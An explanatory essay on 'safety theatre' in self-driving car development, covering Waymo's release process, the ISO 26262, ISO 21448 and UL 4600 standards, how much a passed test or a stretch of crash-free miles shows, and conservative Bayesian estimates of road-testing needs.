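# Safety theatre in self-driving car development: how passed tests create false confidence

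## How a self-driving car is tested before it carries passengers

Self-driving cars undergo extensive analysis and testing before they carry the public, but some still fail afterwards in ways this work did not reveal. In September 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, installed a new version of its driving software across its fleet, and its cars began to drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo reported the failure to the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the formal review that safety-relevant updates go through before release.

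A safety activity is any work done to make a system safe or to show that it is safe, such as an analysis, test, review or audit. Safety theatre is safety activity that raises confidence in a system but neither reduces its risk nor could reveal it. It can happen without anyone intending to deceive. The outcome alone doesn't show whether a review was theatre, because a good test can also miss problems. Telling theatre from useful testing requires some knowledge of what the tests are and what each could have shown.

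### The system under test

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole task of driving without a human watching the road. The term excludes driver-assistance features, which a person has to supervise. An ADS works in a loop. Its software uses data from cameras, radar, microphones and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to identify vehicles, people, lanes and signals. It then predicts what other road users will do, plans a path and a speed, and steers and brakes to follow the plan. An error early in the loop affects the later steps, so a faultless planner can still produce a dangerous manoeuvre from a wrong prediction. The school bus failures followed a change to the prediction method.

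The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developers intend the ADS to drive. Evidence that a car is safe within its ODD is weaker evidence that it is safe elsewhere. For example, driving well on residential streets at 25 mph does little to show that a car can handle freeways. If the car encounters conditions outside its ODD, or one of its parts fails, the ADS has to bring it to a reasonably safe stop without human help, for instance by parking on a side street.

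"Driverless" means that nobody in the car is driving or ready to take over, but a person elsewhere may still be involved. When a situation is unclear, Waymo's cars can request remote assistance from someone who can answer a question or tell the car to pull over, but cannot steer it.

A failure mode is a distinct way in which the system goes wrong, and it can occur many times. For example, driving past a stopped school bus is a single failure mode, though Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for it.

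### From hazard analysis to field monitoring

By its own account, Waymo has published more about its process than any other developer. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes each of its methods, and *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the criteria for approving a release. Although both are the company's descriptions of itself, they are the best public guide to the usual order of work, which other developers follow with variations.

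Testing starts on paper with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways the car could hurt someone and what could cause each of them. A fault tree works backwards from an outcome, such as brakes that do not respond, to everything that could produce it, while failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from the ways each part can fail to the consequences. Waymo also uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for accidents that can arise from the way components interact even when each one does its job. The resulting list gives each hazard a likelihood, a worst plausible severity and a remedy. It is meant to show that the developers anticipated the dangers, but it includes only those that somebody thought of. Waymo counts the step as complete when its teams have carried out all the analyses in scope and have met and checked the resulting requirements. A separate assessment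 grades how broad and deep the analyses were.

Each remedy then becomes a requirement, a statement precise enough to check. A car that will drive at highway speed needs sensors with a longer range than one that stays on slow streets, so engineers specify the range in metres. They verify that the part meets the requirement and validate that a part which meets it serves its purpose. A part can pass verification and fail validation only if a requirement is wrong or missing. Waymo attaches measurable checks to every requirement and assesses the risk of each one that has not passed. These checks can't reveal a missing requirement, so Waymo also relies on its other methods, and on cars already in service, to find gaps.

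Most test driving takes place in simulation. By 2020 Waymo had driven 20 million miles on public roads and billions in simulation. Much of the simulated testing uses scenarios, which are specified traffic situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. These tests are meant to show that the ADS can handle situations its developers foresaw. Waymo takes scenarios from its own driving logs, crash databases and its test track, and its engineers invent others. One programme consists of thousands of situations in which another road user does something that calls for immediate braking or swerving. Analysts compare the outcome with that of a modelled human driver who is sober and looking at the danger. They score the scenarios in groups, so a group can pass even if the ADS did worse than the modelled driver in some of them. In a second kind of simulation, meant to give a crash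 rate for ordinary traffic, engineers replay recorded drives with the new software in control and estimate how often it would have crashed.

Closed-course tests put the real vehicle on a private track. Engineers can stage a chosen scenario with real brakes and sensors, then use the measurements to check the simulator. If the simulated car stops in a shorter distance than the real one, any near miss in the simulation might be a collision in the real car.

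The car is next tested on public roads with a safety driver, a trained person who sits at the wheel and can take control. When the safety driver takes over, engineers simulate what the car would have done if left alone. They use the results to predict a collision rate, which they compare with that of human drivers in similar conditions. Road testing also exposes the system to unscripted traffic, and Webb and colleagues credit it with revealing previously unknown risks. According to their figures, Waymo had driven 20 million miles by September 2020, but only 74,000 of them (less than 0.4%) were driverless, and the rest were driven with a human ready to step in.

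The release review brings the results together. Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria, including predicted collisions, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, obstruction of other traffic, and cybersecurity. The owner of each method reports on it, a steering committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board of executives decides. The board weighs the twelve results by judgement rather than by formula because, Favarò and colleagues write, nobody can currently add up the risks from so many different sources into one number. The paper is candid about this limit, and probably right, but it does not give Waymo's targets, so an outsider cannot tell how hard the criteria are to meet. There is also no industry standard to compare them with, since Waymo says the industry has not agreed on how to determine readiness.

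When the board approves a release, it can also stagger the rollout across the fleet, exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog from the operational design domain (ODD), and cap the miles the cars may drive in each city. Suppose a release contains an unknown failure that injures someone once per million miles on average. A cap of 100,000 miles reduces the expected number of injuries to 0.1, compared with ten over ten million miles. However, there is about a 90% chance that the failure will not appear before the company lifts the cap.

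Field monitoring continues for as long as the cars operate. Waymo collects reports from vehicles, staff, riders and the public, and engineers on call day and night can take some or all of the fleet off the road. The findings show whether the predictions the board relied on were right, and reveal problems that the earlier steps missed. Field monitoring picked up the first school bus event.

### Three standards and one definition of safety

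Two of the main standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and it is unreasonable when society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the context. No activity is free of risk, so the definition allows for some, and the debate is about how much remains after all planned safety measures are in place. This residual risk includes risk nobody has identified, which causes most of the difficulty because a developer can list the risks it knows about but has to estimate the rest.

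*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that United Nations Regulation 157 and the European Union's 2022 rules for automated vehicles consistently use human driving as the baseline for safety. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) explains that makers seeking approval under international rules must also supply an argument that the vehicle is safe.

ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers faults such as a chip that fails at random, a broken wire or a bug in the code. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and by how easily someone could control the situation. Worse ratings bring stricter requirements. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that the controllability rating is a poor fit for a car with nobody at the wheel. A larger limit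 is that the standard deliberately covers only departures from the intended function and assumes that the function itself is safe. The scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, a draft for the next edition that went to ballot in October 2026, still excludes the nominal performance of the electronics.

A car can be dangerous even when nothing in it is broken. ISO 21448 covers this problem, which it calls "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. The current text is the first full edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022); a second edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026. The standard deals with functional insufficiencies, where either the specification is incomplete or the technology cannot do what the situation demands. An insufficiency can go unnoticed until a particular circumstance, called the triggering condition,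 exposes it. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following a long articulated bus. It tracked the front half, disregarded the back half even though its sensors had detected it, and ran into the bus. Looking for broken parts would not have helped much, because someone needed to consider how articulated buses bend.

SOTIF sorts every relevant scenario by two questions: do the developers know about it, and does it lead to hazardous behaviour?

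| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers aim to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the risk left in them is acceptably low. They can evaluate each scenario in area 2, then change the system or restrict where it drives. The scenarios in area 3 are still unknown, so developers have to search for them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates layouts with clutter, narrow passages or blocked views, and a simulator that flags any layout in which the navigation software breaks a safety limit. A flagged layout moves from area 3 to area 2, and then to area 1 once engineers have found and demonstrated a remedy.

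This picture is sensible, but the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it and doesn't directly measure risk, as Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. A team could move a thousand scenarios out of area 3 and still leave one there that kills people. Nor can anyone see how big area 3 is. Developers have to show with sufficient confidence that the risk from unknown scenarios meets their criteria, and ISO suggests 16 methods for evaluating that risk, but *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard contains no method for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur. A count of scenarios found therefore measures work done, and how much it reveals about what remains depends on how the search was run. ISO 21448 does at least require a plan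 for field monitoring before release, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) includes among the tasks of that monitoring a check on whether the residual-risk estimate made at release was accurate.

UL 4600 comes from the American standards body UL. Its current edition, the third, dates from March 2023 and added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard prescribes no particular design process or test. Instead, the developer has to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. A simulation result or a hazard list has to support a stated claim, and a reviewer can ask whether it does. The standard also encourages developers to consider the vehicle's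 total risk, whereas practice under ISO 26262 tends to take hazards one at a time. Its weakness is that the people who write the safety case also define in it what "acceptable" means.

### Identified hazards in an open world

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a legal scholar at the University of Miami, think the definitions need replacing. They write that carmakers identify hazards, analyse the risk of each, reduce those risks until none is unreasonable on its own, and then deem the vehicle safe. This works reasonably well for an ordinary car, because the list of hazards is fairly complete and a human driver deals with anything missing from it. A driverless car has to handle the unlisted objects and events itself, and new ones keep turning up. If those events have a heavy tail, meaning that very many kinds are each very rare but together common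 enough to matter, a developer can deal with every identified hazard and still release a car with substantial risk.

The operational design domain (ODD) does not fix the problem with the definition. A safety case covers a given environment, and in older systems a person kept the machine inside it, as a pilot avoids weather the aircraft cannot handle. An automated driving system has to detect for itself that it has left its ODD, and machine-learned software is poor at detecting things that were missing from its training data. Koopman and Widen give the example of a system trained on too few people in yellow clothing, which might fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person.

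Koopman and Widen also think the standards count too few things as harm. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Some of the robotaxis had stopped as a precaution, and no incident was definitively shown to have hurt anyone, but a blocked fire engine is plainly a safety problem. They would therefore define safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which an acceptable level of risk is only one. They would also drop the "given environment" from the definition of a safety case and make handling newly found hazards part of safety engineering for the whole life of the vehicle.

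Some of this criticism is harsh on ISO 21448, which has an area for unknown hazards and, since 2022, a clause on what to do after release. The two authors grant that the standard allows for repeated improvement, but object that it still presumes an absence of unreasonable risk on the first day. They find UL 4600 better here because it allows for doubt about the initial judgement and requires safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities whose thresholds give warning that a claim in the safety case may be false. Developers can also look beyond the list while keeping the old definition. One of Waymo's twelve criteria, for example, takes account of how fast its engineers are still discovering new scenarios with a high potential for injury.

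A better definition would not find any missing hazards, and constraints set by many different stakeholders could be harder to test against than a risk target. The stronger argument for changing the definition is about incentives. Koopman and Widen argue that companies that want to comply cheaply will choose the least expensive reading of a definition, and one based on identified hazards lets them stop once they have addressed the hazards they listed themselves.

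## When a passed test is evidence of safety and when it is theatre

The phrase "safety theatre" adapts "security theater", which the security writer Bruce Schneier uses of airports, office buildings and hospitals.

### From security theater to safety theatre

Schneier's *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) describes security theatre as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". The essay gives the example of a maternity ward where every newborn wore a radio tag that set off an alarm at the door. The United States had seen about 233 infant abductions in 22 years, against roughly 4 million births a year, so the risk to any one baby was about 1 in 375,000. Schneier thought the tags were there mainly to reassure the mothers, and approved of them because the mothers overestimated the danger and the tags brought their fear closer to the actual risk. More often, Schneier added,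 politicians and companies use theatre to make people feel safer without doing the hard work of protecting them.

That definition depends on a measure's purpose. Mother Jones' *Security Theater* (2009) quotes a later wording of Schneier's that depends on the measure's effect, which is to make people feel more secure without improving their security. The example is a guard who checks photo IDs in an office lobby, although nobody has explained what a photo ID proves. A definition by effect suits self-driving cars better because outsiders can seldom see a developer's motives, and engineers who sincerely trust a useless test are as badly misled as anyone else.

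Koopman applies the phrase "safety theater" to road testing in *Tesla's Autonomous Vehicle Testing Makes Everyone a Crash Test Dummy*. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, other companies said that their own testing was safe. Koopman complains that outsiders could hardly tell which companies were safe and which were practising safety theater, since none would pledge to follow SAE J3018, the industry's standard for testing prototypes on public roads. A pledge would have helped a little, but unless someone checked that companies kept it, outsiders would still have had trouble telling them apart.

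Schneier's defence of theatre doesn't apply to a release review. If nervous passengers underrate a safe car, reassuring them could bring their beliefs closer to the truth. But the executives who decide on a release need an accurate estimate, whether or not it is reassuring. People can also stay reassured for too long. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, a report of a talk, records an objection from the audience that people still feel safe after the real situation has worsened, and then underestimate the threat.

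### Probative blindness

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), the safety researchers Andrew Rae and Robert Alexander use "probative blindness" for what happens when safety activities provide unwarranted assurance. They find it in historical accidents and in everyday safety work where nothing has gone wrong yet. They aim to describe its features well enough that people can examine the activities they rely on now. The property to examine is an activity's probative value, meaning how much its result should change a reasonable person's belief that the system is safe.

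A safety exercise can create false confidence without being theatre. Suppose engineers hold a hazard workshop, find three real dangers and fix them. The workshop has reduced risk, so it wasn't theatre. But if the company then treats the finished list as proof that no other dangers exist, its confidence is unwarranted. A test that can't detect a danger is also different from one that detects it only roughly. A rough test doesn't mislead people who give its result only a little weight.

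The term "probative blindness" was already in use by December 2014, when the engineer Peter Bishop posted a message titled *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan* to a safety mailing list. Bishop described a lecture on the subject by John McDermid, which he said was about people who ignore contrary evidence or don't seek it, and thought the idea might apply to the 787's battery. Those two habits need different remedies. Managers who ignore a failed test need to be replaced or overruled, because the test itself worked. That wouldn't help if nobody had run a test that could fail, since even better managers would have had no contrary evidence to act on.

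In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe and caught fire, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) calls the failure purely technical. According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor. The same document describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it so. A written argument can read equally well whether or not the pipe is exposed, so somebody has to inspect the pipe.

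### Would the result have been different if the car were unsafe?

A useful test gives what philosophers call a "sensitive" belief. In *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, Enoch and Spectre define a belief as sensitive if, roughly, the person would not have held it had it been false. Looking at a table is normally a good way to learn that it is red, but not if the table would have looked red whatever its colour. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, has a similar standard for experiments. A claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed an error had there been one. Gardiner (2022) and a co-author connect the two ideas through "relevant alternatives", the particular ways of being wrong that the evidence has to rule out.

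Real tests catch some unsafe cars and miss others, so the answer has to be a matter of degree. The likelihood ratio supplies it:

likelihood ratio of a pass = (chance that a safe car passes) ÷ (chance that an unsafe car passes)

Multiplying the odds that the car is safe by this ratio gives the updated odds after a pass. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, so the pass is not evidence of safety.

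Suppose a reviewer is 50% confident (odds of 1 to 1) that a new release is safe, meaning that the car's true rate of serious crashes is below some agreed limit. The reviewer can look at one of two tests, with pass rates invented for illustration. The first is a fixed suite of scenarios, and engineers have adjusted the software until it passes them. This practice leads to "overfitting and false confidence in safety", according to *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019). The second is a fresh test that the engineers have never seen.

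| | Tuned suite | Fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe cars that pass | 99% | 90% |
| Unsafe cars that pass | 90% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.1 | 9 |
| Belief that the car is safe after a pass | 52% | 90% |
| Belief that the car is safe after a failure | 9% | 10% |
| Chance of a pass, before running the test | 94.5% | 50% |

In a hypothetical set of 200 releases, 100 are safe. The tuned suite passes 99 of the safe releases and 90 of the unsafe ones, so only 52% of the releases that pass are safe. The fresh test passes 90 safe releases and 10 unsafe ones, so 90% of the releases that pass are safe. A reviewer who gives a pass on the tuned suite the same weight as a pass on the fresh test will be 90% confident that a release is safe when only 52% is justified, a false confidence of 38 percentage points.

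The tuned suite almost never fails a safe car, so it looks like the better test to anyone who counts only false alarms. A failure on it is about as strong evidence that a car is unsafe as a failure on the fresh test, so it is worth running to catch major faults. But cars hardly ever fail it, so a pass is a poor reason to launch.

It would take about 23 passes on tests this weak to match one pass on the fresh test, and only if each of the 23 tests could catch unsafe cars that the others miss. Running the same suite 23 times wouldn't be enough, because an unsafe car that passes once will most likely pass again.

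A test's likelihood ratio also depends on which danger it is used to assess. Suppose the fresh test covers only pedestrians. Cars that are unsafe around pedestrians pass it 10% of the time, while safe cars and cars that are unsafe only around school buses pass it 90% of the time. If half the unsafe cars are of each kind, their overall pass rate is 50%, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.8, and a pass raises belief that the car is safe to 64% instead of 90%. For the school bus danger alone, the ratio is 1, so even an excellent pedestrian test is theatre when someone presents it as evidence of safety around school buses.

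A good record of correct verdicts also does not show that a review has any value. *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Alexander, 2022) discusses experts who always give the usual answer and are nearly always right, yet add nothing to the rule of thumb. If 99 releases in 100 are safe, a board that approves everything is right 99% of the time. But its approval is no evidence of safety, because it approves safe and unsafe releases at the same rate, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.

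The denominator of the fraction is hard to estimate in practice. A developer can measure how often cars it believes to be safe pass a test, but it usually has to guess how often unsafe cars pass. Field records alone don't show this, because a release that fails the review never reaches the road. The calculation is still worth doing with rough numbers, because someone then has to state the guess and defend it.

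False confidence does more harm if it discourages other precautions. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, argues in *False Sense of Security* (2018) that every visible precaution makes the remaining ones feel less necessary, and that this becomes a problem when people's sense of safety increases more than their actual safety. He cites a survey of healthcare workers who had had a flu-like illness, in which 45% of those vaccinated against flu had gone to work sick, compared with 29% of the unvaccinated. The survey can't show that the vaccine caused the difference, and Sandman notes that people who take one precaution are often more likely to take others. The effect on car developers could go either way, but a company that thinks it is at 90% has less reason to run the next test than one that knows it is at 52%.

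### Safety work and the safety of work

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) offers one explanation for why organisations run so many weak tests, even though these give little reassurance. It distinguishes the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury, from safety work, which is what an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as holding reviews and writing assessments. Because injury prevention is extremely hard to measure, organisations rely instead on evidence that safety work was done. For a driverless car, the safety work is the hazard lists, review meetings and safety case, and the counterpart of the safety of work is how the car behaves on the road.

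Safety work improves safety only through a chain of causes. In a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (2020), Rae gave the example of a safety induction, which protects a worker only if it teaches them something that changes what they do and so reduces the danger. Similarly, a hazard workshop for a car has to change a requirement, which has to change the software, which has to change what the car does in traffic. If any link breaks, the workshop produces minutes and a signed form but doesn't make the car safer. David Provan, the other speaker, had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic weedkiller.

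Rae and Provan call safety work primarily a performance, and some observational evidence supports this. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, social and "demonstrated" safety (proving safety to outsiders), and found it harder to bring about physical changes to the workplace. They often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. Audits may have the same problem. Ben Hutchinson's research, as Bateman summarises it on *Safeguard* magazine's forum, found that safety audits were poor at picking up the weak signals that come before a disaster and worked more as a source of comfort.

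UL 4600 requires developers to produce a safety case. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) report in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that little to no research has investigated whether safety cases lead to safer systems, although almost every safety-critical industry uses them or something equivalent. They may still work well. The comparison with factories and building sites also has limits, because a simulation engineer who finds a bad lane change can have a colleague fix it that week, while a safety poster works only if it changes what workers do.

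Safety work done for show has its uses too. Rae and Provan point out that an organisation that did no safety work could not convince anyone that it was doing enough, and would have to stop its main business. A robotaxi company has to persuade regulators and cities. The danger comes when the company's own board, which has the power to order a better test, is also persuaded by a document written for outsiders.

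### When reasonable beliefs turn out false

Even a severe test rests on the assumption that it resembles the real world in the ways that matter. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, explains why nobody can be sure of this. An unlimited number of factors might affect a result, but testers can control only a finite number, so they have to judge which are relevant. That judgement is a theory about the world, and testing it would require further judgements of the same kind.

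John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, uses the term "epistemic accident" for a failure caused by a false design assumption that experts had good grounds for holding at the time. Testing doesn't expose the error because the testers share the assumption. In 1988 the fuselage of a Boeing 737, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, tore open over Hawaii. Its designers had misunderstood how aluminium fatigues under a specific combination of manufacturing flaws, rivet layout and salt air, so neither their experiments nor the certification tests included that combination.

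A less deadly example is a genetically modified bacterium that a German company designed to turn plant waste into alcohol. The US Environmental Protection Agency first tested it in sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon put the live bacterium into soil with its normal microbes, the wheat growing there died within two weeks. Downer's third case, the flooding of the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, is more doubtful. The plant's defences and the models used to check them assumed the same largest possible earthquake. That assumption matched the best science when the plant was built, but Downer concedes that seismology had arguably moved on by the time of the accident.

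In the terms of the worked example, a shared false assumption lowers the likelihood ratio to 1 for one kind of danger while everyone involved believes it is 9. This could easily happen with a self-driving car. If engineers assume that pedestrians never walk backwards, and build both the prediction software and the simulated pedestrians on that assumption, the car will pass every pedestrian scenario, but the passes won't be evidence that it is safe around people who walk backwards.

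Downer contrasts these epistemic accidents with the "normal accidents" of the sociologist Charles Perrow, in which ordinary faults, such as a stuck valve and a dead warning light, combine in a way so unlikely that it may never happen again. Investigators learn little from a normal accident. An epistemic accident can recur until engineers correct the false belief behind it, but they can also learn useful lessons from it. Downer thinks airliners became so safe because the industry investigated its accidents thoroughly over tens of millions of flights and kept to similar designs, so that old lessons still applied. If a driverless car's software changes often, its past record is weaker evidence that it is safe now.

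The concept could become an excuse, since any developer can say after a crash that its beliefs were reasonable. Downer's account guards against this by requiring that the grounds for the belief were good before the event, and by excluding repeats once experts have identified the error. Before Waymo's school bus failures, nobody could reasonably have believed that stopped school buses don't matter, because traffic laws require vehicles to stop for them. A reasonable false belief would have to be about something narrower, such as how the new prediction method would affect the car's response to a bus. Once engineers understood that error, another failure from the same cause would be an ordinary one.

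### Is the label unfair?

Engineers have good reason to dislike the word "theatre". Testing is finite, so it always leaves some failures undiscovered, and after a crash a critic can always name the test that would have caught the problem. Finding a failure after launch, as Waymo did with the school buses, may count in the developer's favour, because it shows that someone was still monitoring the cars. Rae says it can be rather unfair to tell people who have devoted their working lives to workplace safety that they are doing the wrong thing.

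It is also easy to accuse a company of safety theatre. Sandman has collected examples of people warning that a precaution gives a "false sense of security", and finds that they almost always say this about precautions they already dislike. Flu experts, for instance, say it about face masks, but stop when hospitals make unvaccinated staff wear them. A company's rivals or opponents can use "safety theatre" in the same way. Anyone who uses the phrase ought to name the activity, the danger it was supposed to reveal, and the reason it could not have done so.

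With that condition the label seems fair, because it no longer condemns a process for missing something. The defence from monitoring is sound for the monitoring itself, but it doesn't raise the likelihood ratio of the tests that the car passed before launch, and members of the public bear the risk until the monitoring works. Like any other test, monitoring is evidence of safety only if its reports would look different for an unsafe car.

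When a part fails after passing a test, it may have broken since the test, or the test may have been unable to reveal its weakness. OE Digital's *Sedco 711* reports a case on the drilling rig of that name. The crew pressure-tested a valve from above and then ran an inflow test, which checks that fluid from the reservoir can't enter the well. The valve passed both tests, but later the well began to flow, and the valve gave way when the pressure in the well fell below the reservoir's. Running the same tests on a valve known to leak would help to show which explanation is right.

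Developers can check how well a test suite catches dangerous faults by planting some on purpose. They make 20 versions of the driving software, each with one dangerous fault, and count how many fail, without telling the people who run the suite about the faults. If 18 fail, the suite passes about 10% of unsafe versions like these, so a pass is real evidence of safety. If only two fail, it passes about 90%, and a pass is very weak evidence. The result applies only to faults like the planted ones, so even a suite that catches all 20 may miss a kind that nobody thought to plant.

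A developer with an incomplete test suite can still be honest about what a pass shows. It can say which dangers the suite would probably miss, claims no more confidence than the suite's record of catching deliberately planted faults supports, and limits the fleet while other dangers remain unknown. A developer is blind to its suite's gaps if it can't say what result would have changed its mind, or if it has been treating passes as strong evidence and then finds that the suite misses most of the planted faults.

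Calling a test deliberate theatre requires evidence of what people knew. That evidence would include internal estimates more pessimistic than the public ones, a test that managers dropped or softened after the car failed it, or a failed result left out of the safety case. Sandman's column allows for a middle category of people who did not set out to mislead but should have known they were overstating a precaution. A company falls into this category if it keeps citing passes from a test suite after its own engineers have shown that the suite misses dangerous failures.

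## What miles driven without a serious crash can and cannot show

Road miles avoid one weakness of a test suite, because engineers can't choose the traffic or repeat it until the software passes. But a run without a serious crash is still a passed test, and it is weak evidence of safety if it covers too few miles. With a few assumptions, we can calculate the likelihood ratio of this test.

### The zero-failure rule

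Let R be the highest rate of deaths per mile that a tester will accept. A car at exactly that rate gets through one mile without a death with probability 1 − R, and through n miles with probability (1 − R)^n. For a tiny R this is almost exactly e^(−Rn). The tester wants a distance so long that such a car would complete it by luck with a probability of only 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. Setting e^(−Rn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives the zero-failure rule:

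n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ R

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the acceptable rate, a car has to drive about three times the average distance between deaths at that acceptable rate without a death, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing this with 95% confidence would take about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The distance rises to about 420 million miles at 99% confidence and falls to about 64 million at 50%, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components.

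Here, "95% confidence" means that a car exactly at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of driving this far without a death. It doesn't mean that the car is 95% likely to be safer than the limit. Many good cars would fail too. A car 20% safer than the human average has a 9% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a car twice as safe as the average has a 22% chance. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about one time in four.

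A death does not necessarily end the test, but the car must then drive farther to show the same limit. The tester calculates the probability of seeing no more than the observed number of deaths, instead of the probability of seeing none. At 95% confidence, the car needs about 435 million miles in total if there is one death, 580 million if there are two, and 1.6 billion if there are ten.

Kalra and Paddock also asked two harder questions: how far a fleet must drive to estimate its death rate to within 20%, and how far a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers must drive to show that it is safer. The first requires enough miles to observe about 96 deaths. For the second, five billion miles would give only an even chance of detecting the difference, so they also calculated the distance for an 80% chance.

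| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher, with no event at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car 20% better than humans is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

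The distance in the bottom row depends heavily on how much better the car is than human drivers. If it is only 5% better on deaths, the distance is 215 billion miles. If it is far better, the distance shrinks, but Kalra and Paddock's formula becomes unreliable because it approximates the number of deaths with a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the RAND analysis and two from industry for this. For a car 80% better than humans, the formula gives about 180 million miles, which can't be right because even a run with no deaths has to reach 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million, which a large commercial fleet can drive.

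The time needed is also disputed. Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a mailing-list exchange in which Derek Jones, who writes on software engineering, called RAND's figure of 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly". Jones pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, of City St George's, University of London, replied that RAND was asking whether a company can justify mass operation before it starts, and that a fleet of 100,000 cars is already in mass operation. He compared this with airliners, where most large types have been safe but the regulator still has to decide whether a new type will be.

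### How much evidence from before road testing can add

The zero-failure rule uses no information about a car except its mileage. Strigini and his colleagues think the calculation should start from what the developer already has good reason to believe. Two papers do this with a method called conservative Bayesian inference: *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020).

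Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible crash rate before the test. Nobody has grounds for that much detail, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience can be too optimistic. The conservative method starts with a few statements that the developer can defend. It then uses whichever distribution consistent with them gives the least confidence in the car's safety.

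For a car that has not yet had a death, the calculation needs four inputs:

- p, the death rate that the developer wants to show the car is below
- ε, a stricter rate that the engineers designed the car to meet
- θ, the confidence before road testing that the car meets ε
- n, the number of miles driven without a death

The worst case puts all of θ on a car that only just meets the design target. It puts the remaining probability on a car just worse than p, because that is the unacceptable car most likely to survive n miles. After the test, the confidence that the car is below p is at least:

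θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

This is the same updating of odds as in the release review example. The starting odds are θ ÷ (1 − θ), and the likelihood ratio of the run is e^((p − ε)n). Suppose p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of it. The likelihood ratio of 275 million miles without a death is then about 15. What that is worth depends on the starting confidence:

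| Confidence before road testing | Miles without a death needed to reach 95% | Confidence after 275 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million | 62% |
| 50% | 300 million | 94% |
| 90% | 76 million | 99% |

A developer with good evidence from before road testing may therefore need about 200 million fewer miles than the zero-failure rule requires, while one with weak evidence needs more than the rule requires. Short runs add very little confidence in either case. For example, 20 million miles without a death, roughly the distance Waymo had driven by 2020, would raise 90% confidence to just under 92%.

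The calculation is reliable only if θ is justified, and safety theatre can inflate θ. A developer might claim a θ of 90% because its car passed a tuned test suite, when the suite justifies only 52%. Its arithmetic would be correct, but it would conclude that 76 million miles were enough when it needed about 290 million.

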